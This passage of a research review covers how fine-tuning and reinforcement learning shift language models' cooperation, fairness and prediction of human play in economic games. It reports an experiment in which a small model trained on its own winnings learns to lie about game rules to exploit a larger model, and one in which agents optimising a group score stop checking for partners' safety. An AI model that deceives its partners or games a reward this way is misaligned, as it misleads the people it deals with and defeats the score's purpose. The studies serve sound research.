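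Fine-tuning had the opposite effect in the traveler's dilemma, making the models more cooperative by about 28 points. In this game, two players each claim an amount, both receive the lower claim, and whoever claimed less takes a bonus from the other. A high claim is the cooperative one because the pair does best if both claim the maximum, but each player can gain by claiming slightly less. Liu and colleagues exclude this game from their averages because it has more than two options.

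### Base models that almost always contribute

The averages combine model families with very different results. The next table gives each family's contributions in the public-goods game at the highest return, again with 40 visible rounds, for the base model, the fine-tuned version and the final version. The last column shows how much cooperation changed, in percentage points, when players could see 40 rounds instead of 2, averaged over the six games with two options.

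| Family | Contributions (%) | Effect of the longer history |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 99.8 → 40.7 → 34.1 | 0.0 → −16.1 → −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 98.6 → 35.6 → 3.8 | +0.9 → −5.6 → −9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 8B | 98.5 → 50.6 → 45.4 | +1.4 → −6.0 → −12.9 |
| Mistral / Zephyr 7B | 47.9 → 56.8 → 90.6 | +1.3 → −2.4 → −4.4 |
| InternLM2 7B | 36.9 → 46.4 → 54.4 | −7.6 → −2.3 → −2.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 20.3 → 8.5 → 16.1 | +1.7 → −13.5 → −8.9 |
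| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | 16.8 → 63.9 → 50.7 | −6.0 → −10.9 → −19.7 |

Average contributions in the public-goods games fell only because three base models contributed nearly every time and contributed less after training. In the other four families, contributions rose from 30 per cent in the base models to 44 per cent after fine-tuning and 53 per cent after the last stage. They also rose at the lowest return, from 26 to 34 to 41 per cent. The data therefore do not show that training generally makes models contribute less.

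Those three base models may have been choosing the first option listed rather than cooperating. SmolLM2's base model contributed 99.8 per cent of the time when each unit returned 0.8 and 99.9 per cent when it returned 0.4, so the cost of contributing had almost no effect. It also chose the cooperative option at least 99 per cent of the time in the other four two-option games in the first table. But in the traveler's dilemma it claimed about 4 on a scale from 0 to 100, close to the least cooperative answer. A habit of choosing the first option would produce all of these results if the prompts listed the cooperative action and the lowest claim first.

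Liu and colleagues report no test with the options reversed, though other work suggests that one was needed. Cooperation in Bin Tareaf's small models changed by as much as 58 points when he swapped two options. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a standard questionnaire about choosing how to divide points with someone else, and found that reversing the options tended to lower the models' apparent concern for others.

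Running both orders would separate the habit from the preference. Let d be a model's preference for contributing and s its preference for whichever option comes first, both measured in log-odds. Then

log-odds of contributing when it is listed first = d + s

log-odds of contributing when it is listed second = d − s

The average of the log-odds in the two orders is d. A model that contributes 99 per cent of the time in one order and 10 per cent in the other has log-odds of 4.6 and −2.2, so d is 1.2, which corresponds to a contribution rate of about 77 per cent without the habit. If the model contributed only 1 per cent of the time in the second order, d would be zero and the model would have no preference.

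The other base models were hardly more responsive to the payoffs. Mistral's contributed 48 or 49 per cent of the time at every return, which is close to chance, and InternLM2's contributed 35 to 38 per cent of the time. In a straight-line fit to all four returns, lowering the return (m) from 0.8 to 0.4 reduced contributions by an average of about 3 percentage points in the base models and 10 in the trained versions. Fine-tuning at least seems to have made the models react to what a contribution costs.

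That reaction also needs some caution because, in the common-pool game, the final version of DeepSeekMath took the smaller amount in 9, 36, 34 and 9 per cent of decisions as the gain from taking more rose in equal steps. A sensible response to the incentive would not rise and then fall. The two middle settings were not in the study's original set of payoffs, so the researchers may have run them somewhat differently.

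### A longer record of the game

The main claim of *COOPSHIFT* is that a longer visible history lowers cooperation more in trained models than in base models. Extending the history from 2 rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by about 1 point in the base models, 8 in the fine-tuned versions and 11 in the final ones. Fine-tuning accounts for 6.9 points of the difference in this drop between the base and final versions, and the later training stage accounts for 2.8.

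Seven families are too few to measure either step precisely. The 95 per cent interval for the fine-tuning step, calculated from the reported means and spreads, runs from about −13.7 to −0.2 points, so it only just excludes zero. The same calculation for the later step gives about −6.9 to +1.2 points, so that step may have worsened the decline or had no general effect.

The three base models that nearly always cooperated also affect this result, because they had little room to react to a longer record. Their families show an average extra decline of 10 points after fine-tuning, compared with under 5 in the other four, one of which (InternLM2) moved the other way. The memory result is more robust than the result on contributions because it keeps its direction without those three families, though it is then only about two-thirds as large.

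A second set of tests gave different checkpoints the same record, which removes the effect of playing against copies of themselves. The tests also varied what the prompt said about future rounds. This made almost no difference in the public-goods game, where the models, averaged over all training stages, contributed 73.7 per cent of the time in a final round and 73.2 per cent when another round was nearly certain. In the common-pool game, the prospect of more rounds raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 after fine-tuning and 25 after the last training stage.

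The game's history mattered more. When the prompt described a continuing game, hiding the record of earlier rounds raised contributions from 42 to about 58 per cent in the fine-tuned versions and from 41 to about 63 per cent in the final ones. When the prompt said that the round was the last, hiding the record raised average contributions by 16 and 12 points respectively, but the model families differed so widely that these averages are weak evidence. People who stop contributing because others have let them down also respond to earlier rounds, whereas a selfish player in a last round would ignore the record and keep the unit.

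### Predicting what people will do

None of these results shows whether training moves a model towards human behaviour or away from it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, addressed this by having models predict human players' decisions rather than play the games. They collected 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and a trained version from the same developer, and 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. Most of the trained versions had undergone both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

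The set most relevant to fairness contains 1,788 decisions from a bargaining game. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrinks each round, and if they never agree, both get nothing. The last round is an ultimatum game. In earlier rounds, a player who rejects an offer may be punishing the proposer or may expect a better offer. The other sets come from price negotiations, a game in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer, and two repeated games with two options each, one of which is the prisoner's dilemma.

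For each human decision, the researchers gave the model the rules, the history up to that point and the start of an answer. They took the model's probabilities for the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then correlated these probabilities with what people had done and recorded which model of each pair had the higher correlation.

| Human decisions | Base model predicted better | Trained version predicted better |
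|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games with two options | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games with two options | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the first four rows, the base models won 213 comparisons to 22, or nearly ten to one. The result did not depend on using different prompt formats, since the base models still won about five to one when both models received plain text, and when both received the chat format that only the trained version had been trained on. Asking the models to take a selfish or a fairness-minded view also made little difference.

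The base models' typical advantage in correlation was between 0.04 and 0.11 in the repeated games with two options, which include the only cooperation game in the set. In bargaining, it was 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for the largest. The filters removed about half of the possible comparisons, either because a model put too little probability on the valid answers or because neither model predicted people well. The base models still won under every threshold that Shapira and colleagues tried.

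The trained versions did better when there were no earlier rounds. They beat the base models in all 12 types of one-shot game tested, and by 61 to 32 in the first round of the bargaining game. From the second round on, the base models won the bargaining game by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a normative bias. In their view, training teaches a model how people ought to behave, which predicts a simple, isolated choice fairly well but misses the bluffing and retaliation that develop over several rounds.

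"Normative" behaviour here can mean either what raters approve of, such as sharing and cooperating, or the textbook solution for rational players. These can conflict, since the textbook solution to a prisoner's dilemma is to defect. The evidence for the bias in one-shot games concerns the textbook solution. The trained versions' predictions correlated more closely with the game-theoretic equilibrium than the base models' did (0.41 compared with 0.28). A model that had learned to expect textbook play would show the same pattern without having acquired any norm of fairness.

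The base models' success may also have a simpler explanation. From the second round on, the prompt contains earlier moves by the same person. A base model is trained only to continue a passage in the way it began, so it may be good at predicting refusals from someone who tends to refuse, without modeling the person's reasons. It would not have this advantage in a first round. Shapira and colleagues leave open which part of the history helps the base models. They could find out by replacing the person's earlier moves with someone else's while keeping the opponent's moves the same.

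Their account of how training could narrow a model's expectations is more specific. Preference training usually rewards approved answers while penalising the model for straying too far from where it started. In theory, the best outcome for such training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the reward for the answer and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose a model initially rejects a low offer 30 per cent of the time, and raters prefer acceptance by enough to make the difference in r/β equal to 2. The odds of accepting rise by a factor of 7.4, and rejections fall to about 5 per cent. A moderate preference for agreeable answers could thus remove most of a model's refusals, which would fit the reluctance of models such as GPT-4o to turn down unfair offers. Nobody has shown, however, that raters actually mark refusals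 down in this way.

### A small loss across many experiments

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about psychology experiments in general. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 people. It covers memory, language, gambling, learning and economic games, including repeated two-player games and a public-goods experiment on punishment.

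Researchers gave each model the transcript of a person's session and scored how well it predicted each of the person's responses. The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the response, so lower is better. A model that gave a person's choice a 50 per cent chance scores 0.69, and one that gave it 40 per cent scores 0.92. Trained versions scored worse than their base models in almost every comparison, whether they were trained to follow instructions, reason step by step or handle images.

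Trained versions are consistently but only slightly worse than their base models at predicting people. Binz and colleagues found an average loss of 0.11 standard deviations from instruction training and 0.14 from reasoning training. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a gap of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the base model would be better than one from the trained version about 53 times in 100. The gap grew across generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people.

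Training lowered the fit in every area of psychology, including economic games, with the largest drops in language and reasoning tasks. The paper gives no separate average for the games. Its support for the result on repeated games is not fully independent, because both studies use the same human data for some of those games. Its transcripts also include each person's earlier responses, so the base models' skill at continuing a pattern could help them here too.

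Overconfidence does not fully explain why trained models predict human answers less well than their base models. A model that assigns 99 per cent probability to the most common human answer scores badly whenever someone answers differently. But overconfidence alone would not change how often the model's most likely answer matches people's, and Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often after training.

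Supervised fine-tuning can apparently preserve or strengthen human patterns in a model when the training examples show what people did. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in earlier experiments, predicted people's behavior on new tasks better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations. Ordinary assistants are instead fine-tuned on examples of good answers.

### Cooperating, resembling and predicting

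These studies measure three different things: how much a model cooperates, how closely its play matches people's in average, spread and reactions, and how well it predicts people's choices. Prediction depends on the probabilities the model assigns to those choices, regardless of what it would choose itself. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Suppose that people in some game contribute only if their partners have contributed, which happens half the time. A model that always contributes cooperates more than people do but does not behave like them. A model that contributes at random half the time matches their average but predicts individual decisions no better than chance. A third model might always keep its own money yet correctly predict that people will copy their partners. The correlation that Shapira and colleagues use would not show that a model consistently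 overestimates generosity, because adding 20 points to every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged.

In the public-goods game, fine-tuning made the models less cooperative and, by a crude measure, more like people. Over the four returns, base models contributed 58 per cent of the time on average and fine-tuned versions 37.7 per cent, which equals the human average in the meta-analysis that Affonso cites. The measure is crude because the fine-tuned average combines model families that contributed anywhere from 7 to 54 per cent. The prediction studies, by contrast, found that trained models generally describe people less well than base models do. Models can also differ from people by being more generous, as in the dictator game, where three of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested gave away more than people do.

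A model can also answer differently when asked about its own choice than when asked about other people's. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* found this in its questionnaire on dividing points. On average, it found no relation between a model's questionnaire answers and its default play in the paper's games.

A model's own play is the most important evidence of whether it has inherited a fairness norm. A base model that predicts human play well has learned human patterns of reciprocity and refusal, or at least can continue them. A trained model could keep that knowledge but play differently itself, much as a selfish proposer can know exactly which offers people will reject.

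### Which stage changed the play

The largest average changes in *COOPSHIFT* appear at the supervised fine-tuning stage, which changes what a model tends to choose but also teaches it to answer a question at all. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models in several different orders but always began with supervised fine-tuning, because the models needed it to give an option number where one was expected. Shapira and colleagues got usable answers from base models only by starting the answer for them in a fixed format. With looser prompts, the probability on valid answers fell from about 90 per cent to below 10. A difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version may therefore reflect the base model's noisy answers as much as a change in norms.

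The fine-tuned and final versions are easier to compare, since both can answer. In single-round public-goods decisions, the last stage of training raised contributions by 8.6 points on average, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 15. Over 200 rounds, the average difference was close to zero and varied enormously between model families. The single-round result gives some support to Araujo and Uhlig's suspicion that preference training makes models more generous, at least in isolated decisions like those in most experiments on giving.

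*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* points out that a single sequence of training stages cannot separate a stage's own effects from those carried over from earlier stages. It therefore compares five paths, in which supervised fine-tuning is followed by nothing, by preference training, by reinforcement learning, or by both in either order. Nobody has yet made this comparison for cooperation in games. *COOPSHIFT* also relies on the developers' releases, which differ in training examples, rewards and methods. SmolLM2's fine-tuned version came from a slightly different base model than the one tested.

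Its most detailed sequence follows the Nemotron-Cascade family through seven checkpoints. The table gives average cooperation in the first five games listed earlier.

| Checkpoint | What the stage trained | Single decision (%) | 200 rounds, 40 visible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Text prediction | 55.4 | 46.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating example answers | 39.9 | 45.5 |
| Preference training | Answers people prefer | 55.9 | 38.6 |
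| Instruction-following reinforcement learning | Obeying explicit constraints on the answer | 67.1 | 53.1 |
| Mathematics | Correct results | 65.8 | 54.2 |
| Programming | Code that passes tests | 61.4 | 53.4 |
| Software engineering | Repairs close to a reference | 62.4 | 52.0 |

Preference training raised cooperation in single decisions but lowered it in long games. The next stage, which rewarded the model for following instructions such as limits on an answer's format, raised cooperation in both, by 14.5 points in the long games. The reason is unclear, since that reward doesn't involve other players. The three later stages used ordinary task-reward reinforcement learning and left average cooperation in long games almost unchanged.

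One would expect this from the orthogonality argument when a habit of cooperating does not affect the score. DeepSeekMath's results are harder to explain this way. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems cut its contributions in the public-goods game from 36 to 4 per cent at the highest return, and its volunteering from 46 to 17 per cent, although no reward in that training depended on how it treated anyone. The same version still joined the assurance project in 61 to 88 per cent of decisions. Joining is profitable there if enough others join, so the model had not simply stopped choosing cooperative options. It may have become better at working out which choice earns more in the current round, or its training may have drawn out a textbook approach to anything that looks like a numerical problem.

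## What happens when models are trained on their own winnings

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems never rewards a model for keeping money from another player. Having a model play a game many times and rewarding it for its own winnings is a more direct test of whether a fairness norm survives task rewards. A short calculation shows how fast fairness should decline where it lowers those winnings, and what could prevent the decline.

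### What the arithmetic predicts

The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from a training experiment. Suppose a model plays a single round of a public-goods game with e points. It contributes all of them with probability p and otherwise keeps them. Each point it contributes returns m to it, and it receives its share of the other players' contributions, S, either way. Its expected winnings are

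(1 − p)e + pme + S

Policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, changes the model in the direction that raises this number. If the training acts directly on the log-odds of contributing, ln(p / (1 − p)), each step is proportional to

(m − 1)e · p(1 − p)

This is negative whenever m is below 1, so contributions fall. It is small when p is close to 1, because a model that almost always contributes rarely tries keeping its points, and training can only reward choices the model sometimes makes.

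GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time in Li and Shirado's game, where e was 100 and m was 0.5. With those values, the step is about −1.9, compared with −12.5 for a model that contributes half the time. If training proceeds in many small steps, a model that starts at 96 per cent takes about 18 times as long to fall to 50 per cent as one that starts at 60. The decline doesn't stop, but it starts so slowly that it could easily be mistaken for a norm that resists training.

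Suppose the training also penalises the model for departing from its starting point, as preference training usually does. It then maximises the winnings minus k times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The model settles where

final log-odds = 3.18 − 50/k

The 3.18 is the log-odds of the original 96 per cent, and the 50 is what a contribution costs the model.

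| Weight of the penalty (k) | Final contribution rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 94% |
| 50 | 90% |
| 20 | 66% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.1% |

Doubling the number of points at stake has the same effect as halving k. The same starting model could end up with a contribution rate of 90 or 14 per cent, depending on k and the stakes, so the rate after training is by itself weak evidence of how strong the norm was in the model beforehand.

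The pressure differs for other parts of the norm. A dictator's gift is like a contribution with an m of zero. The giver loses all of it, so giving should fade faster than contributing. In Li and Shirado's games, a player loses 6 points by punishing a selfish partner and 50 by contributing, so from the same starting rate, the pressure against punishing would be about an eighth as strong.

In the ultimatum game, responders set a floor on what a proposer can profitably offer. Suppose they accept only offers of 3 or more out of 10, and the model starts by offering 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often. These offers earn it 0, 7, 6 and 5, an average of 4.5. Training makes an offer more likely when it earns more than the average, so even splits become more common at first. As offers of 2 disappear, the average climbs above 5 and even splits start to decline. The model's offers become fairer for a while,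 but it ends up offering 3, the lowest amount responders accept. Researchers who stopped training early could conclude that training on winnings had made the model fairer.

The lowest offer a proposer can safely make depends on the responder. Against people, proposers earn the most by offering 40 to 50 per cent, according to Güth and Kocher, so a model trained against human-like responders could keep making nearly even offers just to maximize its winnings. If the responder is also trained on its winnings, it will refuse less often, because refusing an offer of s costs it s. The proposer can then safely offer less. Refusals of tiny offers should last longest, because they cost the responder least.

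Repeated play can reverse this. If a responder refuses 2 once and then receives 4 in every later round, refusing earns more than accepting 2 every round whenever the chance of another round is above one half. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a similar effect in Q-learning agents, which are not language models. They keep a running estimate of how much each choice will earn in the long run. Past experience and expected future rewards lead the responders to hold out for fairer offers. Q-learning agents also reach fairer outcomes than agents that imitate whoever is doing better.

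The Q-learning agents came to make fair offers without training on any text about fairness. A language model that still makes fair offers after being trained on its winnings may therefore have learned to do so from the game. To find out whether an inherited norm survived that training, researchers would need to test the model where fair offers don't increase its winnings.

### Small models playing for themselves

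In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained several small language models on their own winnings in three ten-round, two-player games. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 4 to 8 billion parameters.

One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Piche and colleagues removed the game's name and called the options A and B to make it harder for the models to rely on memorized descriptions of the game.

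In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and the players value at least one kind differently. Both can see all the values. Each player says how many of each item it wants to keep, and if the claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims. The pair earns the most points when each item goes to the player who values it more, but each player earns more for itself by claiming everything.

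Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. Each player receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors, and ten coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state their claims. If both claim all ten coins, each gets five, so one earns 50 points and the other 5, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the other earns 100 and the average is 50. The player with the winning hand changes from round to round, so both gain from this in the long run, but only if they can trust each other.

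The training method was a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model plays copies of itself in groups of games that share the same random events, such as the hands dealt. The method compares a player's earnings from a given round onwards with its average in the group's other games, and makes the player's words more likely if it earned more. Each player's reward counts only its own points, and the method treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment.

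In all three games and all the model families, average rewards ended at the level of greedy play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models settled on mutual defection. In Split No-Comm, they learned to make the highest claim for every item, including items worth little to them. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other honestly which hand they held and then both claimed all the coins. A training run in the prisoner's dilemma took about six hours on a single high-end graphics processor, so removing cooperation this way takes little compute.

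The training also did little to keep the models close to their starting point. The penalty for departing from the original model had a weight of zero in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.001 in the two other games. Because payoffs in those two games were divided by 100, the 0.001 weight corresponds to a k of roughly 0.1 on the scale of the earlier illustration.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) got the same result in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with a different training algorithm and an even smaller model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Two copies, trained separately on their own returns in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, converged on mutual defection, with an average payoff of 1.

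It is clearer that training ended in greedy play than that it removed an initial cooperative norm. All the models in Piche and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma began with average rewards above the greedy level of 1, but choosing at random would earn 2.25, so this is weak evidence of such a norm. In the two splitting games, Llama and Gemma started with low rewards and moved straight to greedy play. Only the Qwen models' rewards rose above the greedy level before falling back to it.

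### Why selfish training misses profitable cooperation

Mutual defection is a poor result even for a selfish player. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, cooperating for all ten rounds earns 30 points, while defecting from the start earns 14.

Training on individual winnings leads a model to the better strategy only if its partners already punish defection sharply enough. Suppose the partner remembers only the previous round and normally cooperates. One defection earns the player 5 points instead of 3. If it lowers the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by d, and the player then goes back to cooperating, the player loses 3d points on average in that round. Piche and colleagues weighted the next round at 90 per cent of the current one in training, which reduces the loss to 2.7d. Defecting therefore earns more unless d is above 0.74.

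If a model forgives defection too readily, its partner learns to defect. Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly copied its partner's last move in Affonso's games, had a d of about 0.89 there, which would be strict enough to prevent this with these payoffs. If the starting model is too lenient, both copies learn to defect, and soon neither has any cooperation to lose by defecting. An inherited tendency to be generous then preserves cooperation less well than a tendency to retaliate.

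### Learning to cheat a larger model

Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 7B against GPT-OSS-120B, which stayed fixed and used its low reasoning setting. The small model did badly at first in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps it began to take advantage of the larger one, and the gap between their rewards kept growing. The reported figures are averages over three runs.

The small model sometimes won by lying about the rules of rock, paper, scissors. For example, when it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it said that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and told GPT-OSS-120B to claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted. In one example that Piche and colleagues examined, GPT-OSS-120B worked through the arithmetic in its reasoning but never considered that the other model's statement might be false. They saw the same kind of exploitation in a single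 run against GPT-5 nano, starting after about 150 steps.

The small model came to lie more often because it earned more when its partner believed the lie, even though nobody rewarded lying itself. The copies that trained against each other had stayed honest about their hands, perhaps because there is nothing to gain from deceiving a partner that claims everything regardless. The experiment shows that a cooperative model can be easy to exploit for a model trained on its own winnings. It doesn't show that the small model was the better bargainer in general, because a learner facing a fixed opponent has unlimited time to find one weakness.

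### Training reciprocity directly

To keep cooperation alive, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. In ordinary training, a move's credit is its advantage, meaning how much better the player did from that point than usual. Let A be the player's advantage in the current round and B the partner's. Let H be the sum of the player's own earlier advantages, with recent rounds counting most. Advantage Alignment uses the credit

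A + βγBH

where β sets the strength of the extra term and γ is the discount on later rounds. If the player has been doing well, H is positive and moves that help the partner gain credit. If the player has been doing badly, H is negative and moves that hurt the partner gain credit instead. The formula thus builds reciprocity into the training.

Suppose a cooperative move lowers the player's advantage by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2. Under ordinary training, the move's credit is −1, so it becomes less common. With a β of 1, a γ of 0.9 and an advantage of 2 in the previous round, H is 1.8 and the extra term is 0.9 × 2 × 1.8, or 3.24. The move's total credit is 2.24, so it becomes more common. If the previous round's advantage was −2, the total credit is −4.24 and cooperation falls faster than in ordinary training.

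Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 2.96 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma when trained this way, close to the 3 points of full cooperation. Without the extra term, it averaged 1.0. This comparison is based on three runs per condition. The method also raised the average reward in the splitting games, from 83 to 111 in Split No-Comm and from 29 to 41 in Trust-and-Split.

The method did not work every time. Piche and colleagues report that two of eight runs turned greedy. Their training curves show two greedy runs in each of the splitting games and one unstable run in the prisoner's dilemma. The failing models also began to break the required format. When they tried the method on OLMo 3 7B in Trust-and-Split, with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, all three runs collapsed into malformed text.

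The next table gives rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen models trained in three ways. "Summed reward" means each player's reward was the total of both players' points.

| Player's training | Partner's training | Player's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own winnings | Own winnings | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Own winnings | 17.5 | 50.6 |
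| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own winnings | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Models trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to greedy partners. When Piche and colleagues trained a new model on its own winnings against a fixed Advantage Alignment model, the new model learned to cooperate because cooperation earned it the most.

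The last row of the table shows the limits of this reciprocity. The models trained with Advantage Alignment took more than their share from partners that always cooperated. This was clearer in Split No-Comm, where the models earned 134 points and their partner earned 103. A player that valued fairness for its own sake would not take advantage of a partner that never retaliates, so these models seem to have learned fairness as a means to an end.

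Their retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma isn't costly punishment either, because defecting against a defector earns 1 point, while cooperating earns 0. Results from these games therefore don't show how own-winnings training or Advantage Alignment would affect costly punishment, the most distinctive part of the human norm.

None of the three games is an ultimatum, dictator or public-goods game. All three have only two players, and the models are small by current standards. Piche and colleagues also report no tests of the greedy models outside the games they were trained on. A model that learned to claim every coin might still split money evenly when a prompt describes an unfamiliar situation, such as a dictator game.

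### Rewarding the group's total

The summed reward preserved cooperation almost perfectly among models that shared it, and the public-goods illustration explains why. If a model's reward is the whole group's winnings, a contributed point is worth nm, where n is the group size, and each training step becomes proportional to

(nm − 1)e · p(1 − p)

With four players and an m of 0.5, this is positive, so contributions rise. They rise even if the model gives each other player's points less than full weight, as long as that weight, w, is above (1 − m) / ((n − 1)m), which is one third here.

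Rewarding the total affects fairness differently in the other classic games. A dictator's choice doesn't change the total, since any split of 10 dollars adds up to 10, so the reward favors neither sharing nor keeping. In the ultimatum game, refusing an offer reduces the total from 10 dollars to zero. A responder trained on the total learns to accept 1 cent even more reliably than a selfish one, because by refusing it would lose the reward for all 10 dollars. The training would stop responders from enforcing fair offers and give proposers no reason to make them. This is consistent with the results for the models in the table that cooperated with each other but earned only 17.5 against a greedy partner.

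Developers can also change the payoff for contributing. In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in a public-goods game where language models take turns working on a joint answer and each sees what came before. They redesigned the reward so that putting in effort is the best choice for every player at every point. The only equilibrium is then for everyone to contribute. The study does not test whether a fairness norm survives a conflict with self-interest, because the redesigned reward removes that conflict.

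Rewarding a good group outcome can also eliminate the helpful act that was supposed to produce it. In Malenfant (2026), *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, two agents each choose an option, and one of each agent's options is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up the chance of a private reward. It can then post a warning. Malenfant scored the agents partly on whether both made the best safe choice.

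He then used a method in which a model reviews scored records of its own play and rewrites its prompt, while its parameters stay the same. The success rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while the share of cases in which it paid to check for its partner fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. The unsafe option had always looked the most valuable, so the agents could avoid it without help. When Malenfant kept the new instructions but broke this pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent. When he reversed the pattern, it fell to zero. The group's score alone would have made the models look like perfect collaborators.

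### Rewarding moral choices

A reward can also refer to morality explicitly. Tennant and colleagues tried this with language model agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used separate rewards based on utilitarian ethics, which judges actions by their consequences, and deontological ethics, which judges whether actions follow a rule.

Under Piche and colleagues' payoffs, a utilitarian reward equal to the sum of both players' points is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when only one player defects and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperating gives the higher total whatever the partner does, so the model learns to cooperate even with someone who always defects. A rule-based reward could instead leave the model its own points but subtract a penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. Defecting gains at most 2 points in a round, so any penalty above 2 makes cooperating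 with such a partner the better choice. The penalty doesn't apply when the partner has just defected, so the model remains free to retaliate, which is closer to human reciprocity than maximising the total.

Tennant and colleagues found that their models carried the trained behaviour over to similar games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that this does not establish that the models learned a general moral principle, because the training and test games are too alike and the training was too long. It also criticises the method for rewarding only final choices, which leaves unclear how the models reach them. Both objections are reasonable. A model that has learned to choose the option that avoids the penalty in several two-by-two games may have learned nothing that applies to dividing an inheritance.

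*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) instead used supervised fine-tuning to produce a self-interested and a moral version of GPT-4o. This is further evidence that developers can give one model very different attitudes to other players. It does not show whether either attitude would last if the model were then rewarded for winning.

Training can also change what a model expects from others. This matters because a player that expects little back may keep its money even if it cares just as much about fairness. *Social Priors* (2026) compared versions of the same models trained towards prosocial or antisocial behaviour in a trust game. Without information about a partner's past behaviour, the prosocial version of a Qwen model sent more money and expected more back than the antisocial version.

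The result for OLMo was different. Its prosocial version sent $3.40 to an unfamiliar person, its original version $2.30 and its antisocial version $1.10. Yet the antisocial version predicted a slightly larger return than the prosocial one, $13.20 compared with $12.60. A lower predicted return therefore cannot explain why it sent less, so the training seems to have changed how OLMo acts on its predictions.

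A partner's good record narrowed the gap between the prosocial and antisocial models only in some cases. After ten exchanges in which the partner reciprocated, the antisocial models in *Social Priors* sent 7.30 dollars to a person described in general terms but only 3.70 to a user of an AI assistant. The prosocial models sent about 8.60 to each. After ten exchanges in which the partner exploited them, the prosocial models still sent 4.30 dollars, while the antisocial models sent almost nothing. Oddly, the prosocial models were more trusting after ten such exchanges than after three, when both groups sent nothing.

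### Does training on other tasks change fairness?

Rewarding a model for something unrelated to sharing, such as correct mathematics or working code, can unintentionally change its fairness, because the same parameters produce its solutions and its offers.

The penalty for departing from the starting model does little to preserve a model's behavior in these games, because it compares the new and old models only on the text they produce for the training tasks. If those tasks are all equations, a model can stay close to its starting point on every one of them and still play the dictator game differently.

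Training on economics problems is an intermediate case, because a model can learn the solution to a game from them without being rewarded for winning one. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, started from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. They fine-tuned it on 868 worked solutions and then used reinforcement learning on 1,800 problems with known answers. Correct answers on 300 new problems rose from 145 to 186.

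Zhou and colleagues then had each version of the model play unfamiliar games against itself and counted how often it reached a Nash equilibrium. Across five games with simultaneous moves, the rate rose from 39 per cent to 47 per cent after fine-tuning and 51 per cent after reinforcement learning. They conclude that solving problems alone had given the model a general tendency towards equilibrium play, and present this as a promising route to aligning models.

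The prisoner's dilemma is the relevant game for fairness, and its equilibrium is mutual defection. The rate of equilibrium play rose from 95 to 100 per cent, or from 19 of 20 games to all 20. The model almost never cooperated before the economics training, so this experiment cannot show that the training made it less cooperative. Equilibrium play is also a bad measure of alignment with human norms, since two players who cooperated in all 20 games would score zero.

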